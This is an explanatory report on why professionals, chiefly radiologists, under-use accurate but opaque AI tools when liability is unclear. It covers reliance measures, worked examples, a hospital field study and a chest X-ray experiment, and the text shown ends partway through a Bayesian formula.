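# Why professionals under-use accurate AI tools when liability is unclear and the tools are opaque

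## What under-reliance is and how it is measured

Many professionals now make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence but keep the final say. For example, a radiologist writes a report after a program marks a suspected fracture on an X-ray, and a judge decides on bail after a program scores the defendant's risk of reoffending. On some of these tasks, the program alone is right more often than the professional alone, yet the two together often do worse than the program. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites eight studies in which people with AI advice scored below the AI on its own.

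Part of that shortfall can arise because professionals overrule or ignore correct advice. The usual explanations are liability and opacity. Liability is the legal duty to pay or answer for harm. It may fall on a professional who followed a tool's wrong advice, and nobody can tell her in advance how a court would rule. Opacity is the user's inability to find out why the tool gave a particular output. Both explanations are plausible, but they may be incomplete. Liability can also encourage professionals to follow a tool, since a doctor who dismisses a correct warning may leave a record of doing so. Researchers measure under-reliance in several ways, and the choice of measure can affect the findings.

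### Reliance, trust and adoption

Reliance means letting an AI's output change or settle one's decision. It is behaviour that an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, whose definitions are still used in work on AI advice, describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and circumstances limit how far that intention becomes behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

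People can also rely on advice from someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence about reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed it, which leaves about 82% of the variation in following unexplained.

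Under-reliance is overruling or ignoring AI output when following it would have led to a better decision. Over-reliance is following AI output when one's own judgement would have been better. Lee and See use the older terms disuse and misuse. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Their example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

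Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is, both overall and in the kind of case at hand. The second match is harder to achieve. Lee and See use calibration more narrowly, to mean that a person's level of trust matches the machine's level of capability. They separate this from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the machine or to the whole. If a tool is excellent on fractures and poor on lung nodules, a radiologist with moderate trust in all its output is right about its average reliability but trusts it too little on fractures and too much on nodules.

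Under-reliance, in the sense used here, can arise only when a professional uses the tool. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish an organisation's decision to buy a tool, an individual's voluntary and regular use of it, and reliance on its output, which presupposes use. The reasons people don't use a tool may have nothing to do with its accuracy or the law. In *It is there, and you need it*, Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024) interviewed five scientists and five software developers at a research centre where uptake of in-house AI software was low, although the scientists had more data than they could process by hand. The scientists struggled with the command line and poor documentation, and one called the installation "absolute hell". Similar problems can reduce usage in a hospital or a court, so a low usage figure is poor evidence of under-reliance.

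### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists studied people's reluctance to use accurate formulas well before the current tools arrived. Its usual name, algorithm aversion, comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), and means preferring human judgement to an algorithm even after seeing that the algorithm does better. In the paper's experiments, participants chose whether to tie their payment to the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human. The proposed explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after both make the same mistake.

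Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. Across six experiments, with tasks that included a visual estimate and forecasts of song popularity, lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The researchers measured weight of advice as the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two, so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Participants did not see how the algorithm worked, which suggests that opacity alone does not put people off. They still gave all advice less weight than it deserved.

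Much of the conflict arises because the teams asked different questions. Logg and colleagues note in a footnote that the 2015 paper concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, and that later writers have cited it as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. Appreciation weakened when Logg and colleagues let people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals with experience in forecasting, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

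All these factors make a radiologist or an auditor more likely to under-rely on a tool. She is an expert, she compares the tool's answer with her own, and over the months she will see it make mistakes. The participants in these experiments were making forecasts and estimates with no patient or client who might sue, so some under-reliance would probably remain even if the liability rule were perfectly clear.

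Later work has narrowed the question but not settled it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly, which suggests that the aversion is partly about control. *Algorithm Appreciation*, Boston University's short summary of the 2019 experiments, suggests that results may differ depending on whether people are deciding for themselves or for others, but leaves this to future research. On advice about people, such as whom to pick as a collaborator, Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues (2026) still describe the evidence as limited and mixed.

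### Two measures of reliance

The standard way to measure reliance borrows a procedure from research on human advice. A professional decides alone, sees the AI's output, and decides again. Only disagreement cases, in which the first decision differs from the AI's output, are useful for measuring reliance. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the professional relied on the AI or on her own judgement. A final decision that goes against the AI's output is an override.

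Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios on these cases:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = initially wrong judgements that the person corrected after correct AI advice ÷ all initially wrong judgements that met correct AI advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = initially right judgements that the person kept after wrong AI advice ÷ all initially right judgements that met wrong AI advice

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Researchers need both measures because an intervention can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed participants similar examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that showed which features had mattered, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

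Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. This means that participants switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the quality of the advice. The team interpreted the RAIR as severe under-reliance and the RSR as a good ability to spot wrong advice, but the second interpretation is doubtful because the two switching rates are nearly equal. When the software highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% while RSR barely changed. The highlights may have helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice a little better, though the rise was only just significant.

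The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that its advice was right exactly half the time, and gave participants no figure for its accuracy. Unaided participants were right about 55% of the time, so following the tool's advice every time would have made them slightly less accurate.

Other studies use simpler measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions a user changed to match the system divided by the number of initial disagreements. It measures how much people rely on the system, but not whether they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten still counted every acceptance of correct advice as appropriate reliance, even when the person had already given the same answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so there is less evidence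 about working professionals. In ordinary practice, doctors also seldom write down a first judgement before looking at the screen.

### One thousand cases

A made-up example shows how the measures fit together. An AI and a professional each judge the same 1,000 yes/no cases. The AI is right in 90% of them and the professional in 80%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on a case the professional gets wrong than on any other.

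| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Professional right | 720 | 80 |
| Professional wrong | 180 | 20 |

A professional who always overrides ends with her own 800 correct decisions. One who always follows ends with 900. The whole difference comes from the 260 disagreement cases, and in those the AI is right 180 times, or 69%. That is a good deal less than 90%, because 80 of the tool's 100 errors fall where a competent person contradicts it. In terms of the two ratios:

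Correct decisions = 720 + 180 × RAIR + 80 × RSR

The formula gives about 831 with the hotel-review participants' rates. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would reach 980. Opacity prevents this, because the professional knows that the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements but cannot tell which ones.

The example also shows a weakness in the older way of counting. The professional who always overrides the AI never relies on it, but her own answers still match 720 of its 900 correct outputs, so by that count she accepts correct advice 80% of the time.

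If she cannot tell the cases apart, she should follow the AI every time. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors are random and undetectable, the decision should go to whichever party is better on average. She will then follow the AI into 80 mistakes that she would not have made alone, each of which is over-reliance under the case-by-case definition. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance on related grounds. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's, and compare it with the level that a rational decision-maker would choose on the same information. In the example the rational level is 100%, so any lower level is under-reliance, even if the individual overrides look sensible.

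Guo and colleagues' framework also separates relying on the AI too seldom (reliance loss) from relying on it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Suppose image quality helps the professional judge when the AI is likely to be right. Half of the 260 disagreements involve sharp images, on which the AI is right in 117 of 130 cases, and the rest involve blurred ones, on which it is right in 63 of 130. The best she can do is follow the AI on sharp images and override it on blurred ones, which gives 904 correct decisions in total. If she instead follows it in 30% of disagreements, chosen without regard to image quality, she makes 830 correct decisions. If that 30% were all sharp images, she would make about 862. Of the 74 correct decisions lost, 42 are therefore reliance loss and 32 are discrimination loss. An explanation of the AI's output might reduce the discrimination loss without changing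 the reliance loss.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, argue that users of large language models often lack a principled basis for judging whether to rely on a specific recommendation. They propose testing each recommendation by asking the model again, reordering the options, adding detail to the situation and trying related situations, to see when it changes. A recommendation that changes when the same question is repeated deserves little weight, but one that never changes may still be wrong.

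Automation neglect is a related error in updating beliefs, in which people give an AI prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants when they combine it with their own information. It can occur even when nobody overrides the prediction outright.

### When an override is reasonable

The rule "always follow the better party" holds only if the professional has nothing to add, and often she does. A doctor may know that an operation last year explains the shadow on a patient's scan, while the program has only the scan. People whom Yu and colleagues interviewed in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector repeatedly said that experience supplies context that models do not capture. If the extra fact brings the AI's chance of being right in this case below one half, she improves the decision by overriding. But an expert can feel she has such knowledge when she has none. One can test this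 by checking whether her overrides, taken together, are right more often than the outputs they replaced.

A published accuracy figure may also not hold locally, because the patients, equipment or mix of cases differ from those in the original evaluation. Suppose the tool from the example is right in only 75% of cases at her hospital. If errors are independent, only the AI is right in 150 cases and only she is right in 200, so the AI is right in 43% of disagreements. She would make 750 correct decisions by always following the AI and 800 by always using her own judgment. An outsider who knows only the 90% figure would wrongly diagnose under-reliance if she overrode the tool.

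The AI's and the professional's errors are probably not independent, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. Suppose both are wrong in 70 of 1,000 cases, rather than the 20 expected if their errors were independent. With the same overall accuracies of 90% for the AI and 80% for the professional, they disagree in 160 cases, and the AI is right in 81% of those.

### Negligence, standard of care and product liability

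Patients and clients who sue a professional usually claim negligence. They have to show that the professional owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused harm. The court judges the professional's conduct, rather than the outcome alone, against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable professional would have done in the same position. Evidence of what colleagues normally do carries much weight, but there may be no normal practice yet for a new tool. Expert witnesses can then disagree about whether a reasonable doctor would have followed an accurate program or trusted her own reading.

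Product liability law makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, in many legal systems without proof of carelessness. The defect can be in the manufacture, the design or the warnings. Jurisdictions differ on whether software is a product, and a single error does not clearly make a tool defective if it is right 90% of the time.

Professionals notice that liability is unclear. One participant interviewed by Yu and colleagues put the clinicians' question as "Who is liable? Is it the AI?", then listed the vendor, the programmer, the health system and the doctor as other possibilities. Another said that someone who is liable for a patient and pays a lot for malpractice insurance does not want instructions from a program unless its makers take over the liability. Some vendors offer law firms compensation for losses from chatbot errors, but the lawyer remains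 responsible to the client.

Accountability is broader than liability. It means having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish the person who made it, whether or not the law is involved. One interviewee mentioned judges who hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could hurt them in a later election.

### What personal cost does to the decision

A simple model, not based on data, illustrates how such worries can outweigh accuracy. It assumes that a wrong yes and a wrong no cause the same harm, H, as the professional values it. She also incurs a personal penalty, F if she followed a wrong AI or O if she overrode a right one. Let p be the probability that the AI is right when she and the AI disagree.

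Expected cost of following = (1 − p) × (H + F)

Expected cost of overriding = p × (H + O)

Following the AI has the lower expected loss when p is greater than (H + F) / (2H + F + O). With equal penalties the threshold is 50%, as it would be for someone who cared only about the outcome. If H = 1, F = 4 and O = 1, the professional loses far more from a mistake made by following the AI than from one made by overriding it, and the threshold rises to 5/7, or 71%. The AI in the example is right in 69% of disagreements, so a self-protective professional overrides it in all 260. Her expected loss is 360, compared with 400 for following, but 100 more people get a wrong decision. If the penalties are swapped, so that F = 1 and O = 4, the threshold falls to 29%. She then follows the AI every time, and would do so even if it were right in only a third of their disagreements.

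Opacity makes this worse. If she can see that the AI is right in 90% of the disagreements over sharp images, she follows it on those, because 90% is above the 71% threshold, and overrides it on the blurred ones. She then makes 904 correct decisions, even with the lopsided penalties. Without that clue, she knows only that the AI is right in 69% of all disagreements, which is just below the threshold.

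She does not know F or O. If she weighs risks by their averages, only her expected penalties matter. A penalty for following that is equally likely to be 1 or 7 then has the same effect as a certain 4. Most people dislike a small chance of ruin more than its average cost suggests, so for them doubt about F works like an increase in F and pushes towards overriding, while doubt about O pushes towards following. Unclear liability does not by itself favour either choice. If F = 4 and O = 1, and general confusion about the law makes both penalties feel larger by 5, the threshold drops from 71% to 59%, and the professional who always overrode now always follows. Her choice depends on which mistake she believes people would punish harder, and she may be wrong about how jurors assign blame.

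## Radiologists in three departments of one hospital

Comparing groups of doctors who use different AI tools in one hospital gives a rough test of the liability explanation, because they all work under the same law. If the groups rely on their tools to different degrees, the liability rule alone cannot explain the difference. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) made this comparison in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. They studied Urbanside, their name for a teaching hospital in a large American city. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in chest, breast and paediatric imaging, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists were training students and often explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could follow thinking that usually goes unrecorded.

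Each department had one AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had strong published results and gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output. This is close to the standard procedure for measuring reliance, but the paper mostly reports frequencies in words such as "the majority", so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from it.

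### Chest: checking every mark

The chest radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, and the radiologists scrolled through it several times, first in slices five millimetres thick and then in slices of one millimetre. A scan can show hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue or bone. Unlike a blood vessel, which continues from one slice to the next, a nodule ends abruptly. Ribs hide some parts of the lung, and the radiologists often worried that they had missed something.

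The tool drew circles around suspected nodules. In most of the cases the researchers observed, its result differed from the radiologist's, usually because it had marked extra spots. At first this made the radiologists less certain, since they couldn't see why the tool had marked one spot and not another. They then went back to the scan, zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the slices around it, changed the contrast and compared older scans. In one case, the tool marked three spots that Dr T had not flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. Dr F rejected two marks because he recognised them as bits of bone protruding into the picture.

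Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation" for the practices experts use to relate a tool's output to their own knowledge. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists were questioning the scan. They could judge whether a mark was plausible, but they never learned why the tool had made it. They relied on the tool even though it stayed opaque, and one radiologist called it "mission-critical". When it failed to load one afternoon, Dr V messaged the technician, then phoned, worked on another case while she waited, and only reluctantly wrote her report without it.

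### Breast: under three minutes a case

The breast radiologists each typically evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case on average. They had to find abnormal areas on a mammogram and then decide whether each was likely to be malignant. They found the second task harder because the size, shape and edges of an area, the older images and the patient's history often suggested different answers.

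Their tool marked the areas it classified as malignant. It disagreed with the radiologist in the large majority of observed cases, again mostly by marking extra areas. Dr C could not tell why it marked some calcifications, specks of calcium that occasionally indicate early cancer, when others on the same image looked identical to her. She and her colleagues usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," said Dr L. Dr B acknowledged that the tool detected tiny calcifications better than she did, but it also marked a great many that didn't matter.

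All of them still opened the tool's results, so a click log would have shown high use in a department where the output rarely changed a diagnosis.

A radiologist can be right nearly every time she dismisses the tool's marks and still miss a cancer. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that she reads 1,000 mammograms and overlooks one cancer. The tool marks areas she thought normal in 500 of the mammograms, including the one with the cancer. If she dismisses all the marks, she is right in 499 of the 500. If she spends an extra minute on each of the 500, she finds the cancer, but at 100 patients a day she adds 50 minutes to about five hours of reading. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on staffing and on what else she could do with it, and she can't work that out while the next patient's images are waiting.

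### Bone age: enthusiasm and then disuse

Paediatric radiologists estimate a child's bone age to help other doctors decide on treatment for delayed growth or puberty. They compare one X-ray of the hand with a textbook that shows a standard hand for each year of age. Radiologists at Urbanside considered the task simple. One radiologist might make seven or eight of these estimates in a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses.

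The department installed its tool in 2018 and was keen on it. Dr N thought computers were good at matching patterns, and the radiologists agreed to take part in a study of the tool at several institutions. In published tests the tool had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. At Urbanside, its bone-age estimate roughly agreed with the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Dr D began to wonder whether she knew how to read bone ages at all. She and a colleague tried to guess whether the tool gave weight to the wrist bones, but gave up.

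In one case Dr D put a boy's bone age between eight and nine, while the tool put it close to ten. She looked again at the same X-ray and the same textbook, found nothing new and kept her answer. The department's enthusiasm for the tool largely ended with cases like this. The radiologists kept viewing its results but rarely changed a report because of them. Lebovitz and colleagues also write that professionals who did not interrogate a tool sometimes accepted its output blindly, although in most of the cases they describe from these two departments, the radiologists dismissed it.

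The 95% agreement in published tests is compatible with the frequent disagreement at Urbanside because the tests measured agreement on the verdict of normal or abnormal, whereas the radiologists were comparing ages. The tool gave ages such as six years and four months, and the textbook has only whole years. A gap of a few months may not change the verdict, so some of these disagreements probably mattered little to the child. The study does not separate them from the ones that did matter.

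### What checking cost, and what made it possible

The tools took extra time in all three departments, even on simple cases. Radiologists ask a colleague for a second opinion when they are in doubt, which happens regularly but not often, while the tools gave one on every patient. The chest radiologists accepted the extra time because they believed the tool found nodules they would have missed. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy such tools for their promised speed may press doctors to spend less time on each case. Doctors would then be more likely to ignore or accept the output without thinking.

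To check an AI tool's output, radiologists also need other information to compare it with. A CT scan holds far more information than a radiologist takes in on a first pass, so when the tool marks something, she can look at slices and contrast settings that she has not yet examined closely. A hand X-ray is a single image, so a second look mostly repeats the first. The breast radiologists had several views of each breast, older images and sometimes ultrasound or MRI, but they had less than three minutes to use them.

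The bone-age tool could have been less opaque. The researchers learned from published material that its algorithm could produce a map of the image areas that most influenced a result, but Urbanside's version did not include one. A map would have answered Dr D's question about the wrist, though she would still have had to decide whether the wrist was a good guide to this child's age.

### Remaining responsible

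Dr E, a chest radiologist, made the study's clearest remark about responsibility. She knew of no colleague who looked less closely at a case because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". Her department relied on its tool more than the other two did. Responsibility seems to have led doctors there to check the tool's marks, which led them to accept some.

Dr I, in the breast department, described a firmer limit. If an area worried her and the tool did not mark it, "you couldn't use that information and say, 'We're not going to biopsy it'". The tool could only add suspicions. The cost model in the previous section would predict this for a doctor who expects much more blame for a cancer missed on a tool's advice than for an unnecessary biopsy. However, Dr I did not mention the law, and a doctor with no fear of being sued might say the same, because a missed cancer is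 also much worse for the patient.

Dr L once examined new images of a woman whom a colleague had called back the week before. The tool had not marked the area that worried the colleague, and Dr L judged it benign. Radiologists often found nothing malignant after calling a patient back, so taking the absence of a mark into account might have spared some women the extra tests, but it might also have delayed the diagnosis of a cancer. The researchers had no long-term health records to find out.

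Lebovitz and colleagues did not study legal worries, but they list perceived legal risk among the questions for future research. They also suggest that requiring professionals to explain why they overruled an AI result might motivate more of them to examine it.

### What the comparison can establish

| | Chest | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and liability law | Same | Same | Same |
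| Reasons given with the output | None | None | None |
| Main evidence | CT scan, older scans | Mammogram, older images, sometimes ultrasound or MRI | One hand X-ray, textbook |
| Workload | High, no minutes reported | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight a day among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Uncertainty before seeing the output | High | High | Lower |
| Effect of the output on diagnoses | Regular | Rare | Rare |

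All three departments were under the same liability law and had about equally opaque tools, so neither factor can by itself explain why only one department used its tool's results. Both may still have made radiologists in all three departments rely less on the tools. The same law can also worry some doctors more than others, since a missed breast cancer is probably more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a bone age that is off by a year. The study did not measure how exposed to lawsuits the radiologists felt.

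Lebovitz and colleagues propose time pressure, the richness of the images and the tool's perceived usefulness as reasons why some professionals interrogate a tool and others don't. All three differed between the departments, but with only three departments, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The chest radiologists may also have examined their tool's marks because it was the best of the three tools. General attitudes towards AI are a less likely cause, because the researchers found no significant differences in them between the departments. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways.

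It is also unclear whether the breast and bone-age radiologists relied too little on their tools. Without long-term outcomes, the study cannot show that ignoring the tools was a mistake, or that the chest radiologists were right to change their minds. In published research, the CT and mammogram tools performed about as well as radiologists. If a radiologist and a tool are equally accurate, she does as well by always keeping her own answer as by always following the tool, and misses only what careful checking might have added. The tools were also 2019 versions, and a newer one with fewer false marks might take less time to check.

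### Accuracy measured against other doctors

Published accuracy can also mislead. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), by the same researchers at the same hospital, followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluating five AI tools over 11 months. The managers began with a standard score, the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 when a tool ranks every diseased case above every healthy one and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. A mammogram tool had a reported AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than that of the radiologists it was compared with, and a bone-age tool had an AUC of 0.989. The managers then tried the tools on Urbanside's own cases, and all five disappointed them. One manager called a brain-tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp.

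When the managers looked for reasons, they came to doubt the labels, or "ground truth", which are the answers recorded as correct in the cases developers use to train and test such tools. For the bone-age tool, each label was the average of three radiologists' opinions. But radiologists often disagree with one another about bone age, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. No external test can settle who is right, so a high score means that the tool agrees with a few particular doctors.

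Suppose a panel's labels of "normal" or "abnormal" are right 90% of the time and a tool matches those labels 95% of the time. The tool's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how often the panel was right when the two disagreed. The Urbanside pilots had the same weakness, because they mostly compared the tools with the opinions of one or two local radiologists. Their poor results show that the tools disagreed with those radiologists, who may have been wrong.

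Lebovitz and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between know-what, the answer an expert writes down, and know-how, the practice she uses to reach it. For example, radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, but the readers in the mammogram tool's evaluation worked without earlier images so that they and the software would have the same material. Lebovitz and colleagues note that the profession would regard this as malpractice in everyday work. If the tool's lead of 0.11 was over readers who worked this way, it may overstate the tool's advantage over a radiologist working normally.

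Know-how also matters for liability because, according to the 2021 paper, radiologists who are sued over a diagnostic error defend themselves by showing that they followed the accepted steps. An unexplained AI verdict adds little to that defence unless consulting the tool has become an accepted step.

The managers were disappointed by the bone-age and brain-tumour tools but moved towards using them because the existing methods were also poor or inconsistent. They also went ahead with a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency, since radiologists would still read every image and a false alarm would only move a patient up the queue. The future of the two breast cancer tools was unclear because the managers could not establish a benefit that justified the risk of new errors. The researchers' second article, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), advises managers to find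 out what ground truth an accuracy claim is based on.

Radiologists elsewhere also want local evidence. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, 64.7% supported AI as a companion reader, but only 29.4% thought it performed as well as radiologists. Respondents were most confident, at 9.3 out of 10, in AI that had been tested on local data. But local tests can have the same problem with labels. *Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial bone-age tool with radiologists' routine reports on 1,516 hand X-rays, so the tool was again judged against radiologists' opinions.

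### Evidence from other hospitals

Time was also a complaint in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a different tool, one that looks for bleeding in the skull. A third of them agreed that reviewing false alarms took more time than the tool was worth, and only about one in ten reported faster readings. They were much more willing to trust the tool when it agreed with them, although a tool that agrees with them cannot correct their mistakes. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* describes an emergency department where clinicians relied heavily on a fracture-detection tool, and the main barrier to using it may have been an average delay of eight minutes.

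Radiologists elsewhere say they do find things to check on a single X-ray. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI on chest X-rays daily for four years. "If it flags something I didn't see, I'll recheck that spot," said one. Another said that she and her colleagues had learned which findings the tool often gets wrong and rechecked them. A mark on a chest X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, whereas a bone age is one number for a whole hand. The radiologists were describing their own habits, and the study included only people with at least three years' experience of such tools, which leaves out anyone who had given up early.

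In *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch observed and interviewed staff at two Danish hospitals in 2022 and 2023, and found that staff learned when to trust, question or override AI suggestions. At one hospital, breast radiologists received risk scores and short descriptions along with the marks, which is more than Urbanside's tool provided. At the other, a tool graded arthritis on knee X-rays within 25 seconds, and the hospital booked patients without arthritis for an MRI scan within two hours. The hospital had built the tool's output into the next step of care, so staff had a use for it even though it came from plain X-rays.

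Even bone-age tools can come into regular use. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of European radiologists whose departments already had a tool called BoneXpert. The share of the 97 respondents who took more than two minutes to assess a bone age fell from 86% before installation to 21% afterwards. Some of the researchers work for the tool's maker, and only a third of the radiologists they contacted replied. Still, these radiologists had the same kind of X-ray as the department at Urbanside and reported saving time, so the limited evidence in a hand X-ray cannot be the whole reason Urbanside's radiologists set their tool's results aside.

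## Chest X-rays read with and without AI predictions

Researchers at Urbanside had no separate standard for judging whether radiologists were wrong to ignore their tools, and fear of a lawsuit could have influenced the radiologists because their readings affected real patients. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that addresses both problems. The team asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, with and without AI predictions, and compared their answers with those of a separate expert panel. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, first released the paper in 2023, and the team last revised it in August 2026.

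### Four versions of a case

Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals. Another 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools in radiology before. The X-rays came from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each X-ray, the radiologist saw one of four things: the image alone, the image with AI predictions, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

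The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several conditions. Before starting, participants read about its published accuracy, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions, and had to correctly answer a question about whether it used the clinical history. They therefore knew roughly how accurate the tool was and that it used the same image they did, but it was still opaque because they did not learn why it gave a particular probability for a particular patient.

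For each condition, the radiologist moved a slider to show how probable she thought it was, then said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. Measures based on switched decisions, such as RAIR, miss small movements towards the AI's prediction, but a slider records them. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a white area where something other than air fills part of the lung) and an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

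To measure how an AI prediction changes a radiologist's judgment, researchers need her to read the same X-ray with and without it, but she may remember her first reading. The team therefore used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 per condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, the VinMec radiologists read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. The average effects were similar in all three designs.

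The panel had five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, each with at least ten years' experience. A finding counted as present if their five probabilities averaged above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues call this a diagnostic standard and do not claim it is the truth. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mainly order it for patients they already suspect of having the condition.

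### What the predictions changed

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 by the panel's standard, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction reached 0.88. As at Urbanside, the AI's lead depends on whose opinion counts as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the pooled answers of the other participants as the standard, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

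The table shows the average effects, in percentage points of probability, compared with reading the X-ray alone.

| | X-ray alone | Effect of AI prediction | Effect of clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability | 21.2 | −4.0 | −0.1 (no clear effect) |
| Distance from the panel's answer | 22.6 | +0.3 (no clear effect) | −0.9 |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

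AI predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the panel's answer. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, moved their estimates 4% closer to the panel's answer. The effect of the AI predictions depends a little on the standard used to judge accuracy. They made radiologists slightly less accurate when judged against the participants' pooled answers, but slightly more accurate when judged against the plain average of the panel's probabilities, without the 50% cut-off.

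The average effect was close to zero because the predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others. Seeing the AI's prediction brought radiologists closer to the panel's answer when the predicted probability was below 20%, but moved them further away when it was in the middle range. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

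This result is hard to explain by radiologists giving the AI too little weight alone. Someone who under-reacts to good evidence still moves in the right direction, so she gains less than she could but should not do worse on average. Something else must have made the radiologists less accurate in the middling cases.

### Two errors in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with a variant of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It works with odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

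log [p / (1 − p)] = b × log [P(A | disease, s) / P(A | no disease, s)] + d × log [q / (1 − q)]

Here q is the radiologist's probability before she sees the AI's prediction, A is the prediction, and p is her probability afterwards. The fraction after b is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely this prediction is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. The letter s stands for whatever she considers about her own reading when judging that strength.

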